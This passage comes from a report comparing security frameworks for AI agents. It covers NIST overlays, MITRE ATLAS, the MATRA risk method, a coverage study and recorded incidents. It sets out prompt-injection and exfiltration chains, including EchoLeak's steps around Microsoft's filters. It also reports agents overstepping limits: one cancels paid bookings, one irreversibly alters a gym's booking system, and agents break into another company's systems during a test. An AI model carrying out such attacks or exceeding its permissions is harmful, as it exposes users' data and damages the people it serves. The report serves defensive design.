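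AC-6(8) is in none of the three baselines, so the overlay would have to add it. It stops an employee from using the assistant to reach files that the employee is not allowed to see. But it does not stop the confused deputy, because it compares the assistant's privileges with those of the employee, who can email anyone. David C's rule instead compares them with those of the stranger who wrote the email.

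The supplemental guidance in the last row closes that gap. It would rule out an ordinary agent, which reads a message and then picks its next tool call, but would allow plan-then-execute or a dual LLM design. An auditor could test the requirement with planted emails, and the team would look in a pattern catalogue for a design that meets it.

When several agents work together, each needs its own version of these limits, and the overlay also has to cover delegation. Otherwise, an agent that can only search files could get a more powerful agent to send them.

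### The overlays for agents do not exist yet

NIST began the overlay project, originally called COSAiS, with a concept paper on 14 August 2025. It proposed five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI developers. According to DHInsights, the single-agent case covers tools such as company copilots and coding assistants, and the multi-agent case covers agents that coordinate on a complex workflow.

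The agents come last. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January, lists five planned reports in order of release:

1. IR 8605: overview and method
2. IR 8605A: predictive AI, such as a model that scores loan applications
3. IR 8605B: generative AI
4. IR 8605C: AI developers
5. IR 8605D: single-agent and multi-agent systems

NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project COSIS, to match the executive order. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was updated that day. It has the concept paper and the January outline on predictive AI, but no public draft of any overlay and no date for the one on agents.

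The order makes some sense for NIST, because predictive models are older and better understood, and a method that works for them can carry over. But it doesn't help a company deploying agents in 2026, which has to tailor SP 800-53 itself or use someone else's attempt, such as SP-047, despite its gaps.

### Standards and identity for agents

In February 2026, NIST set up a project specifically for agents, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). It belongs to the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose name now includes "Super Intelligence". The initiative supports standards written by industry, works on open protocols that let agents from different makers communicate, and funds research into agent identity and security testing. NIST collected comments on agent security until 9 March, and on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation until 2 April.

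The identity work had produced the most by November. The concept paper came from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems with commercial products. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, says the paper drew about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached. He told a conference that most respondents preferred extending existing identity standards to creating new ones for agents, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

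NIST followed up with a blog post on 27 August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), and a summary of the responses. On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles.

Suppose the mail assistant logs in with an employee's password. If it forwards the invoices to a stranger, the log records the action as the employee's. Under the tenets summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the assistant would have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access would be limited, temporary and easy to revoke, and a person would step in when the risk is higher. Its actions would be recorded in a log that it cannot alter.

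The tenets also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it attempts. Software outside the model makes access decisions by fixed rules, so an email that manipulates the model does not change those rules. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege, separate policy and fixed access decisions. This advice applies to the design of an agent, and it agrees with Microsoft's recommendation to keep the conditions for human approval in code.

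However, a hijacked assistant can still misuse a valid permission unless someone has limited the delegation to the current task. Doing this for every task means asking the employee for consent more often, and Galluzzo warns about "consent exhaustion", which is much the same problem as the Coalition for Secure AI's control fatigue.

NIST acknowledges that technology cannot yet satisfy all ten tenets. It plans a series of demonstrations, followed by a practice guide with example architectures and build details. If NIST completes the guide, it will probably address design more directly than any of the other documents. But it will still mainly cover identity and access, so teams will need another source for how to keep a poisoned calendar entry out of an email.

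### Too general, or general on purpose?

Critics of the AI RMF say it is too general for agents. A developer can work through all 72 subcategories and still not know whether the model that reads email should also be able to send it. NIST has admitted a similar weakness in its incident-response guidance. In a workshop report, IR 8621, it warns that procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST now plans separate guidance for incidents that involve autonomous agents.

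The more specific documents have critics too. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that AI 100-2, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists each cover "only slices" of the threats. Cisco was presenting its own framework as the remedy, so it had a reason to find fault with the others. A broader list of threats would still not answer the developer's question about the send tool.

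The main argument in the AI RMF's favour is that leaving out architecture lets it outlast any one design. In the accompanying roadmap, NIST says it aims for a framework that is "use-case agnostic" and suits organisations of every size and sector. Had NIST prescribed an architecture in January 2023, it would have done so before Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern and two years before CaMeL. CaMeL itself already needed changes once researchers connected several agents. NIST has been revising the AI RMF for more than a year without announcing a result, which is too slow for a design that may need replacing every year.

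That is a good defence of the AI RMF, but durability alone proves little. The question "Has someone evaluated the system's security?" will never go out of date, whatever we learn about agents. The defence also works only if other documents supply the detail, and the overlays and profiles that NIST intended for this are late.

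## What does MITRE ATLAS record, and how does it inform a design?

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public record of how attackers target AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now releases a new version every month. That is far more often than NIST revises its frameworks. A designer can use ATLAS to work out which steps an attacker would probably take against an agent, but it gives only brief help with finding a design that blocks those steps.

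### How ATLAS is organised

MITRE took the structure from ATT&CK, its older knowledge base of attacks on ordinary computers and networks. ATLAS has four main kinds of entry:

- A tactic is something the attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as exfiltration, which means getting data out.
- A technique is a way of achieving it. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques.
- A mitigation is a safeguard that may help against one or more techniques.
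- A case study breaks an attack into steps and labels each one. The attackers may be criminals or researchers.

According to CyberDefenders' guide *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, 14 of the 16 ATLAS tactics come from ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers how an attacker reaches the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on it. Microsoft's testers used both in 2020 against an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They queried the model until they could build a working copy, used the copy to find inputs that the model handled badly, and then got the real model to approve requests it should have refused.

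CyberDefenders considers these two tactics the most important for defending AI, but they matter less for the company's mail assistant. A stranger who wants the company's invoices doesn't need to copy the model and can reach it by email. For agents, the useful entries are mostly techniques under the older tactics, such as collecting data and getting it out.

Each technique also has a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines by the evidence behind the technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. The levels help a team decide what to fix first, but they don't show how often an attack happens. A technique can also move from "feasible" to "realized" as soon as one attacker tries it.

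### What MITRE has added for agents

ATLAS has grown quickly since autumn 2025. The first row below comes from MITRE, the second from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* and most of the third from CyberDefenders. The latest mitigation count comes from EC-Council, a training company whose other totals match those from CyberDefenders.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
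|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0.0, autumn 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.1.0, November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| 2026.05, May 2026 | 16 | About 101 | About 69 | 35 | 57 |

MITRE's (2026) data file for release 2026.07 has the same modification date as the May release, so the totals probably changed little between the two. Because releases are monthly, anyone who cites a count should also cite the version.

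Version 5.0.0 added the first large group of agent entries, which MITRE developed with Zenity. Zenity sells security for AI agents and had already published its own open-source matrix of attacks on them. MITRE's update lists 15 new techniques and sub-techniques, including poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, stealing credentials from that configuration, finding out which tools it has, and using those tools to collect data or send it out.

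The same update lists no new mitigations. The mitigations written specifically for agents appear to have come later, judging by their numbering. They cover tool permissions, human approval and the separation of an agent's components.

Much of the later growth came from Secure AI, a MITRE project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. Cunningham and Dotter say it contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies, covering both language models and agents.

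### One entry from tactic to case study

The technique closest to the mail assistant's fault is AML.T0086, "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", in the exfiltration tactic. MITRE describes an attacker getting data out through a tool that can write or send something. The data is included in an action that looks legitimate, such as sending an email, creating a document or updating a customer record. The tool may be malicious, or it may be a normal one that the agent misuses after a prompt injection. PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes ATLAS entries, lists the technique as "realized".

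The listed mitigations include AML.M0028, which concerns the permissions of an agent's tools. ATLAS adapts the wording of a mitigation to each technique. For a related technique, in which the attacker uses an agent's tools to collect data, PromptRiskDB reproduces three mitigations of one sentence each:

| Mitigation | What ATLAS recommends, in brief | What the designer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
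| AML.M0028, tool permissions | Tools inherit access controls from the user or agent that calls them | What to do when the user's own permissions are too broad |
| AML.M0024, logging | Log requests to AI services to detect malicious queries | Which requests count as malicious, and who responds |
| AML.M0032, segmentation | Separate the agent's components so that an attacker cannot use its tools to collect data | Where to divide the agent, and what may cross the gap |

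Inherited permissions would do little for the mail assistant because the employee it acts for may write to anyone. AC-6(8) in NIST's control catalogue has the same limitation. Segmentation is more promising, and the dual LLM pattern is one way to do it. But a developer could also segment the assistant by putting its file search and its send tool on separate servers while one model still controls both, and the attack would still be possible.

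In PromptRiskDB's copy, the mitigation on human approval (AML.M0029) sensibly recommends matching the amount of oversight to the consequences of the task. It also lists a drawback, as a design pattern would: approvals add work. Microsoft's rule for human approval specifies which component decides when to request it, but AML.M0029 doesn't.

A case study shows how several techniques combine. In one research exercise, which PromptRiskDB also reproduces, the researchers first learned what tools and data sources a company's agent had. They used this to write a prompt that made the agent retrieve an entire file about customer accounts and every record in the company's customer database. A designer could learn from this that the agent's tools should not return a whole database to anyone who asks. Capping the records per request would not have stopped the attack, but it would have made the theft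 smaller and slower.

### From an attack to a design decision

For the mail assistant, a team could describe the theft of invoices as a chain of three ATLAS techniques: prompt injection, data collection through the agent's tools, and exfiltration through a tool. The team can then look for a pattern that breaks the chain, such as plan-then-execute, which breaks it after the first step. Testers can also use the chain to decide what to test, attempting each step separately.

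MITRE is working on software for such tests. Cunningham and Dotter report that the first scenarios include prompt injection against company chatbots, and that MITRE plans to add them to Caldera, its tool for rehearsing attacks. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) explains how MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques on which attackers rely. A chokepoint is a good place to apply a design pattern, because blocking that one technique interferes with many attacks.

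Another MITRE framework, SAFE-AI, links threats in ATLAS to controls in NIST SP 800-53. This suits companies that already have to meet SP 800-53, because they can start with an attack and find a safeguard their auditors recognise. For example, AC-6 (least privilege) would be a natural control for theft through the send tool, though the company would still have to tailor it to the assistant.

Vectra AI, which sells security products, estimates that about 70% of ATLAS mitigations correspond to existing security controls. If that is right, most companies already know of the safeguards, and their main difficulty is applying them to an agent.

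### MATRA: working backwards from the harm

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, offer a way to get from general lists of attacks to the risks of one particular agent. They demonstrate it on an imagined deployment of OpenClaw. A developer who runs an online booking business alone lets the agent answer customer email, run commands and query the live database. The developer gives it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The method has four stages:

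1. The team lists what needs protecting and draws how data moves through the system.
2. The owner rates how bad it would be if each asset leaked, changed or became unavailable.
3. For each serious harm, the team builds an attack tree. The tree divides the harm into objectives that the attacker must achieve, then into techniques, then into the specific routes available in this system.
4. The team rates the likelihood of each route, given the attacker's skill and the existing safeguards, and combines the result with the impact.

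The third stage draws techniques from ATLAS and from documents by OWASP, NIST, Cisco and the Cloud Security Alliance. The paper doesn't separate ATLAS's contribution from that of the other sources.

An attacker will take the easiest route to each objective but has to achieve all of them. The likelihood of the harm is therefore:

likelihood = minimum over objectives of (maximum over routes)

Suppose a customer hides instructions in an attachment to a support email, hoping to steal other customers' records. The customer has to take control of the agent and get the data out. In the default setup, both steps are highly likely to succeed and the impact is high, so the risk scores 9, the maximum.

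The developer might then run the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access. This stops the commands from sending data out, but the email tool runs outside the sandbox. Telegram also loads images automatically, so an image link in the agent's reply can send data to the attacker. The score stays at 9, and falls to 3 only when the developer both restricts who the agent can email and removes suspicious links from its replies. Injection remains just as likely, because the agent has to read customer email to do its job.

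| Harm | Cause | Default score | Change | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records stolen | Malicious customer | 9 | Sandbox without network access | 9 |
| Customer records stolen | Malicious customer | 9 | Restricted recipients and cleaned links | 3 |
| Booking platform overloaded | Competitor | 9 | Limits on database queries | 3 |
| Booking records corrupted | Agent's own mistake | 6 | Read-only database access | 3 |

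The sandbox result is the most useful for a designer because sandboxing appears on almost every list of safeguards for agents, and a team that had implemented it could easily believe it had dealt with data theft.

These scores are structured opinions, since nobody attacked the system to check them. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the trees can include only attacks the analyst already knows about or the lists already contain, and that the formula may underestimate the risk when several moderate routes interact. They have tried the method on only one agent. They recommend separating the model that plans from the model that executes, citing CaMeL, but do not score that design. The study therefore can't show how a full pattern compares with individual controls.

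### Turning ATLAS into rules

MATRA relies on judgement at almost every stage. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) try to limit judgement to a few documented choices and have software do the rest of the assessment.

An assessor inspects a project's files and scores each safeguard from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). The researchers connect these safeguards to ATLAS mitigations by hand, because they consider the mitigations "high level abstractions" that nobody can check directly. Some safeguards are mandatory for a mitigation, while others are alternatives to each other. The strength of the mitigation is:

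strength = min(weakest mandatory safeguard, strongest alternative)

If the mandatory safeguards score 3 and 1 and the best alternative scores 2, the mitigation's strength is 1. The software then rates how feasible each attack technique is, again from 0 to 3. A technique automatically gets a 3 if any mitigation that the researchers class as essential against it is missing.

They applied this to five open-source projects and 54 techniques from ATLAS 5.1.1, then recalculated the results as if each project had perfected up to eight general safeguards, such as scanning for vulnerabilities and listing software components. The combined score fell by between 7% and 18%, but every project still had at least one technique at the highest feasibility. In KServe, which runs AI models on servers, 19 of the 54 techniques stayed at that level because the essential defences against them were still missing.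 General safeguards do not make up for a missing specific defence, which is also a reason to choose patterns for particular attacks.

The researchers also made real changes to copies of two projects, adding a component list and automated code scanning. In each project, one technique moved down by one level.

The calculation is repeatable, but its input scores are less so. Two assessors gave identical scores in 18 of 30 cases, and almost all the others differed by only one level. In one of the larger disagreements, one assessor scored KServe's vulnerability scanning 0 and the other scored it 2. In the experiment with real changes, that same safeguard is recorded as improving from 0 to 3.

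The links between mitigations and safeguards matter even more. When the researchers treated every linked safeguard as mandatory, all 54 techniques were rated maximally feasible in all five projects, both before and after the improvements. They also ran 302 formal checks, which confirmed, for example, that strengthening a safeguard never makes an attack look easier. These checks show only that the software follows its rules, which could still be wrong.

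The study shows that a team can turn ATLAS into a repeatable audit of a software project. But none of the five projects is an agent, and none of the 15 safeguards scored in the experiment concerns which tools an agent may use. The study therefore does not test whether such an audit would find the mail assistant's unrestricted send tool.

### When there is no attacker

In one of MATRA's scenarios, the developer asks OpenClaw to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition about payment, so it cancels paid bookings too. Customers receive false cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to refund them.

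Van hamme and colleagues score this risk at 6, but they use the impact rating for a deliberate attack. Their table rates accidental corruption of the database as less serious, which would make the score 4. Their main remedy, read-only access, would also prevent the agent from doing what the developer asked. They also suggest having a person confirm the change before the database saves it, which fits this task better.

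This failure doesn't fit naturally into ATLAS, because each tactic is an attacker's goal and there was no attacker. MATRA covers it by adding accidents as a separate source of risk and estimating how often the model makes such mistakes. Some ATLAS mitigations, including human approval, would still help. But a team that looked only for ATLAS techniques would have no reason to examine a routine request from the agent's own user.

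## Where do the frameworks overlap, and what do they all leave out?

A pattern author, an OWASP volunteer and a NIST official would probably all advise the company to start by restricting what its mail assistant can do and recording what it does. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in the other four Five Eyes countries, contains the same advice. The agencies released it on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), one of its two American co-authors.

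### Safeguards that nearly everyone recommends

| Safeguard | What the Five Eyes agencies recommend | Who else recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give each agent the minimum access for its task, and revoke extra rights when a sub-task ends | SP-047, OWASP ("least agency"), NIST (AC-6) |
| Separate identity | Give each agent its own keys or certificates, and refuse any agent missing from a trusted registry | SP-047, OWASP's verification standard, NIST's identity tenets |
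| Isolation | Keep high-risk agents in separate domains, with no write access to logs | SP-047, Sotiropoulos for OWASP, NIST (SC-07) |
| Logging | Record tool calls, decisions, and changes to identity or privileges | SP-047, the Coalition for Secure AI, NIST's identity tenets |
| Human approval | Let no high-impact action go ahead until a person approves it | Microsoft, OWASP's maturity model, NIST's identity tenets |

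In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent body of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, referred organisations back to this guidance and also suggested that they have a way to halt an agent. SP-047 includes a kill switch for this purpose.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the documents are not independent tests of the advice they share. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended least privilege in 1975, long before anyone could test it on an AI agent. The groups that publish the guidance also read and review each other's work. The Five Eyes agencies list OWASP, ATLAS and the AI RMF as further reading, and people from NIST sat on the board that reviewed OWASP's agentic list.

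The frameworks also agree less on the details a designer needs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest dividing work among agents with roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". This resembles the dual LLM pattern, but the agencies do not specify what the Reader may pass on. If it can pass on free text, it can also pass on a stranger's instruction, which the dual LLM pattern prevents.

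Human approval raises a similar problem. The agencies want designers or operators to decide when an agent needs approval, such as when it sends data outside the network. For the mail assistant, that could mean approving every message to an outsider, which would risk control fatigue.

The agencies are stricter than most in advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The mail assistant would probably not qualify, regardless of its design, because it searches staff inboxes and shared files.

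The agencies also warn that OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications and MITRE ATLAS may miss attacks unique to agents. That warning was already partly out of date in May 2026, because OWASP had published its agentic list nearly five months earlier and ATLAS had been adding agent techniques since autumn 2025.

### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, tried to measure such gaps. They wrote the paper in March 2026 in response to NIST's request for information on agent security. Their method had four main steps:

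1. They compiled an 86-chapter technical description of systems in which several agents work together.
2. They prompted a generative AI model to look for threats to each part of these systems, and to explain how each threat differed from those facing a single model. This produced about 1,700 candidates.
3. One specialist, certified by the chip company NVIDIA, reviewed the candidates. The team revised or removed those that were redundant, wrong or out of scope.
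4. They organised the threats into 193 items in nine categories, and scored 16 frameworks on every item.

One item concerns misleading approval screens, such as a button labelled "Update customer record" that hides a direct change to a live database. A framework scored 1 on an item if it offered minimal guidance, 2 if its guidance was moderate or indirect, and 3 if it gave a direct and specific mitigation. Its coverage is the share of items on which it scored at least 2.

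They also combined the scores into one measure of maturity:

composite = 0.6 × normalised average score + 0.4 × coverage

The published results fit a normalisation that subtracts 1 from the average and divides by 2. OWASP's average of 1.798 becomes 0.399, and its composite is 0.6 × 0.399 + 0.4 × 0.653 ≈ 0.50. With that normalisation, the formula simplifies to:

composite = 0.7 × coverage + 0.3 × share of items scored 3

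The composite score therefore mostly measures coverage again. A framework that gave only indirect guidance on every item would score 0.7, well above any framework in the study.

The top three were OWASP's agentic work (0.500), a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (0.449), and ATFAA-SHIELD (0.445). Two authors at Amazon Web Services wrote ATFAA-SHIELD, which pairs nine threats with six defensive strategies. The item counts below follow from the published percentages and descriptions.

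| Framework | Coverage | Items covered, of 193 | Items scored 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic work | 65.3% | 126 | 28 |
| CDAO toolkit | 62.2% | 120 | 9 |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 62.2% | 120 | 6 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 102 | 19 |
| NIST AI RMF | 48.7% | 94 | 10 |
| GAO AI Accountability Framework | 40.9% | 79 | 0 |

A framework can count as covering a threat even if its guidance is only indirect, as the last row shows. The 2021 framework from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, covers two-fifths of the threats. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it has no specific technical controls, but they count its general demands for monitoring and human supervision as coverage.

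### How far to trust the ranking

Nguyen and colleagues scored the frameworks themselves and describe no independent second scorer. The specialist reviewed the threats but not the scores. OWASP leads by only six items, so it would tie with the CDAO toolkit and ATFAA-SHIELD if another scorer lowered six of its 2s to 1s. The two assessors in the study by Huang and colleagues disagreed often enough to make this plausible, so the order of the top three is unreliable. The gap between OWASP and the lowest-ranked document, a set of Defense Innovation Unit guidelines that covers 12 items, is too large for this kind of disagreement to explain.

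The ranking also depends on how the threat list is divided. Injection has only seven of the 193 items, or 3.6%, although some items in other categories also involve it. Non-determinism, data leakage and the exploitation of trust have 34 items each, and together make up more than half the score. Dividing injection into 34 items and non-determinism into seven would change the percentages even if the frameworks stayed the same.

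Some of the threats are not clearly about security. In one, a company trains its agents on the preferences of annotators in different regions, and a customer notices that the agents emphasise different things. This is a quality problem with no attacker involved. Nguyen and colleagues say their threats are plausible possibilities and need not correspond to confirmed weaknesses in any product.

The 16 entries are not equivalent either. OWASP's score covers five documents, and the AI RMF's includes NIST's separate taxonomy of attacks. The description of ATLAS uses its spring 2025 release, which predates the first large group of agent techniques, so a new score could be noticeably higher.

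OWASP covers 65.3% of the whole list, so it must cover more than half of at least one category. The abstract's claim that no framework covers a majority of any category, which is one of the paper's main claims, therefore cannot be right.

### The threats with the least coverage

Non-determinism, meaning that a model can respond differently to the same input, was the least-covered category, with an average score of 1.231 across all 16 frameworks. Data leakage was second lowest at 1.340, with weak spots that include text leaking piece by piece while a model is still writing its answer. Trust exploitation, for instance when one agent trusts another too readily, averaged 1.369. Even the best-covered category, memory poisoning, averaged only 1.578.

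These averages include documents written before agents were common, so they understate the coverage of the best frameworks. The CDAO toolkit averages 1.68 on non-determinism and 1.71 on data leakage, largely because it requires continuous monitoring. Both scores are still below 2, which Nguyen and colleagues treat as the minimum for a framework.

None of the 16 frameworks is a pattern catalogue. The plan-then-execute pattern does address part of the non-determinism problem, because its plan stays fixed however the model responds. Nguyen and colleagues praise Google's guidance for a similar feature, its fixed policy checks outside the model. The study can't show how much of the gap these measures would fill.

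On five items, no framework scored above 1. Three concern planning methods that many agents don't use: Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions before choosing one, and hierarchical task networks, which break a goal into smaller tasks. Another concerns attacks that exploit an agent's efforts to save resources. The last is a catch-all labelled "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which would be hard for any document to address. For most companies, these gaps are less worrying than the low scores on data leakage.

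### A second framework may add nothing

Suppose the company already uses OWASP's agentic guidance and considers adding the CDAO toolkit. The combined coverage depends on how many items the two have in common:

combined coverage = coverage of A + coverage of B − coverage shared by both

On these percentages alone, OWASP and the toolkit together could cover anywhere from 65.3% to 100% of the items. The total is 65.3% if OWASP already covers everything in the toolkit. The upper limit is 100% because the two percentages add up to 127.5%, which is the total if overlap is ignored. However, no framework covers five of the 193 items, so the combined total can be at most 188, or 97.4%.

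| Items that both cover | Items that at least one covers | Combined coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 126 | 65.3% |
| 90 | 156 | 80.8% |
| 58 | 188 | 97.4% |

ATFAA-SHIELD also covers 120 items, so the same range applies to it. The two could still differ greatly in what they add, because they may not cover the same 120. The CDAO toolkit has the highest averages on data leakage and non-determinism, which suggests it would add something in those categories, but the category results do not show how many new items it would cover.

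A table of each framework's score on each of the 193 items would settle the question. The company could count the items on which either document scores at least 2, and then check which ones the second document adds, since ten new items about leaking email would matter more to it than thirty about graphics processors.

ATLAS has lower overall coverage than the CDAO toolkit, but it may be the better addition to OWASP for a team that wants specific help. OWASP has 28 items with a score of 3 and the toolkit has nine, so together they offer direct and specific mitigations for at most 37 items, or 19.2%. OWASP and ATLAS could reach 47, or 24.4%.

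### Gaps that a list of threats cannot show

The frameworks also give little guidance on when an agent should be allowed more freedom. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) argue in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* that the AI RMF, the EU's AI Act, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and OWASP's list for language model applications set objectives and controls, but offer no unified way to govern a running agent as its autonomy grows. They propose four stages of autonomy, which an agent moves up through as it proves reliable. At the lowest stage it only makes recommendations, and at the highest it acts with considerable freedom within audited limits.

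The Five Eyes agencies also recommend increasing autonomy gradually and reducing it after failures. In both cases, the company still has to decide how many emails the assistant must handle correctly before it can send messages without review.

Cheng and colleagues present an email agent as an illustration of their proposal, not as an evaluation. In the agent's log, the settings require human approval after the agent has drafted an email, but a language model judges whether it has done so. Ordinary software could make this check instead, as Microsoft advises.

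Some failures come from interactions between components that each seem sound on their own. In one scenario from the Five Eyes agencies, a small coordination flaw makes agents keep replanning until the system runs short of resources. Some calls fail, and agents invent results that other agents accept as true. One agent then selects a malicious tool, which exposes sensitive data. The agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding unsafe interactions across a whole system.

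An ordinary request can also cause harm without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. Few companies would class a gym booking as high-impact, so the shared rule on human approval might not have stopped the assistant. The Five Eyes agencies also advise classifying actions by whether someone can reverse them, which would have been more likely to stop it.

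### How the documents differ

The documents agree on many safeguards but differ in what they describe, who can use them and how someone can check the result.

| Document | Unit of analysis | Main audience | Level of detail | How to test it | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern catalogues | A design | Architects and developers | Specific components and what may pass between them | Attack the system and see whether a forbidden action occurs | Irregular |
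| OWASP Top 10 lists | A kind of harm | Developers, security staff and managers | A short account with several remedies | Use OWASP's separate verification standard | New editions every year or so |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attack technique | Defenders and testers | Attacks step by step, mitigations briefly | Attempt the technique | Monthly releases |
| NIST SP 800-53 | A control | Auditors and security staff | Exact requirements with some values left open | Inspect the settings or try a forbidden action | Slow, with no overlay for agents yet |
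| NIST AI RMF | A result for the organisation | Managers and risk staff | General | Check that the organisation did the work | Still version 1.0, from January 2023 |
| Five Eyes guidance | A recommended practice | Developers, vendors and operators | Mostly one sentence per practice | Varies: easy for a registry check, hard for "interpretability tools" | One edition, from May 2026 |

The testing column needs some caution because the Five Eyes agencies warn that the results of agent evaluations can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions.

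*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, May 2026) includes a similar table, which compares seven existing approaches by main focus, main limitation and place in the paper's own method. That method adapts STRIDE, an older checklist of six kinds of software threat. The paper describes the AI RMF as non-prescriptive and ATLAS as lacking assessment steps, which broadly agrees with the table above. It lists "LLMs only" as the limitation of OWASP's work, but this applies to OWASP's list for language model applications, not to its agentic list. The table has no row for pattern catalogues or SP 800-53, so it doesn't show readers where to find a design or an auditable control.

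Their table also includes their own method, with a dash under limitations, although they acknowledge elsewhere that they tested it on only one chatbot in a sandbox. They ran 50 attack prompts three times each. Removing markup from retrieved documents and placing the text between labels that marked it as an email reduced the attack success rate from 80% to about 15%. The attacks that still worked are consistent with David C's warning about marking text as data.

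## What do recorded incidents show about the frameworks?

Nguyen and colleagues scored frameworks against threats that a language model had helped them imagine. Real incidents let us test whether the guidance would have prevented an actual failure. The three incidents below are very different. Text from outside could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data, a fake email tool copied its users' mail to a stranger, and OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

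The analysis of each incident covers which pattern would have blocked or limited it, which ASI category it falls under, whether ATLAS has techniques that describe it, and which AI RMF function should have caught it. The conclusions are drawn in hindsight, and nobody has rebuilt the systems to test these conclusions.

### EchoLeak: a leak without a send tool

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee a single email. Copilot answers questions by searching the employee's mail and files and passing what it finds to a language model. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

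1. The attacker words the instructions in the email like an ordinary business request, so Microsoft's injection filter misses them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential material.
3. The model writes an answer containing an image, and the image's web address includes the confidential data.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker.

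Microsoft had two more defences. One removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in an alternative way. The other blocked images from unapproved sites, but the researchers got around it by using an approved Microsoft service.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and it became public in June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The only known use of the flaw was the researchers' own demonstration, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call it the first known instance of an attacker "weaponizing" prompt injection to steal data from a live product.

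Plan-then-execute would not have stopped this attack. Copilot's plan would be to search and then write an answer, and the attack follows that plan. All the harm is in the text of the answer, which the pattern doesn't protect. Willison warns that images and links can send data out, but a designer who checked only Copilot's tools might have missed this risk because Copilot could not send email on its own.

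A dual LLM design would help only if the designer also separated the documents. If one quarantined model reads both the attacker's email and the confidential files, it can still write the image address. Map-reduce would use a separate copy of the model to read the email, and that copy would have nothing secret to leak. But map-reduce also strictly limits output, so the employee might get a list of relevant documents instead of a written answer.

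Code-then-execute looks like the best fit, provided the software also tracks where data came from. It would then detect that the answer depended on an outsider's email, and could block any links or images in it.

Reddy and Gujral recommend labelling outside text and telling the model not to obey it. They think a hard separation of this kind could have blocked EchoLeak, but labels do not provide one, for the reasons David C gives. They also report that Microsoft added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. This is much stronger, because the model cannot follow instructions in an email it never receives, but Copilot will miss useful information in those messages.

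EchoLeak falls under OWASP category ASI01, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it as their example of that category. Most of the attack matches ATLAS's techniques for prompt injection and for collecting data through an agent's tools. AML.T0086, exfiltration through a tool, fits less well because the data left through Copilot's answer.

The AI RMF's Measure function was the most relevant here, because determined testers could find a gap in each of Microsoft's defences, as Aim's researchers did. Customers could have used the Map function to notice that Copilot read strangers' mail alongside confidential files, but they had no way to inspect Microsoft's filters.

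### postmark-mcp: a malicious tool

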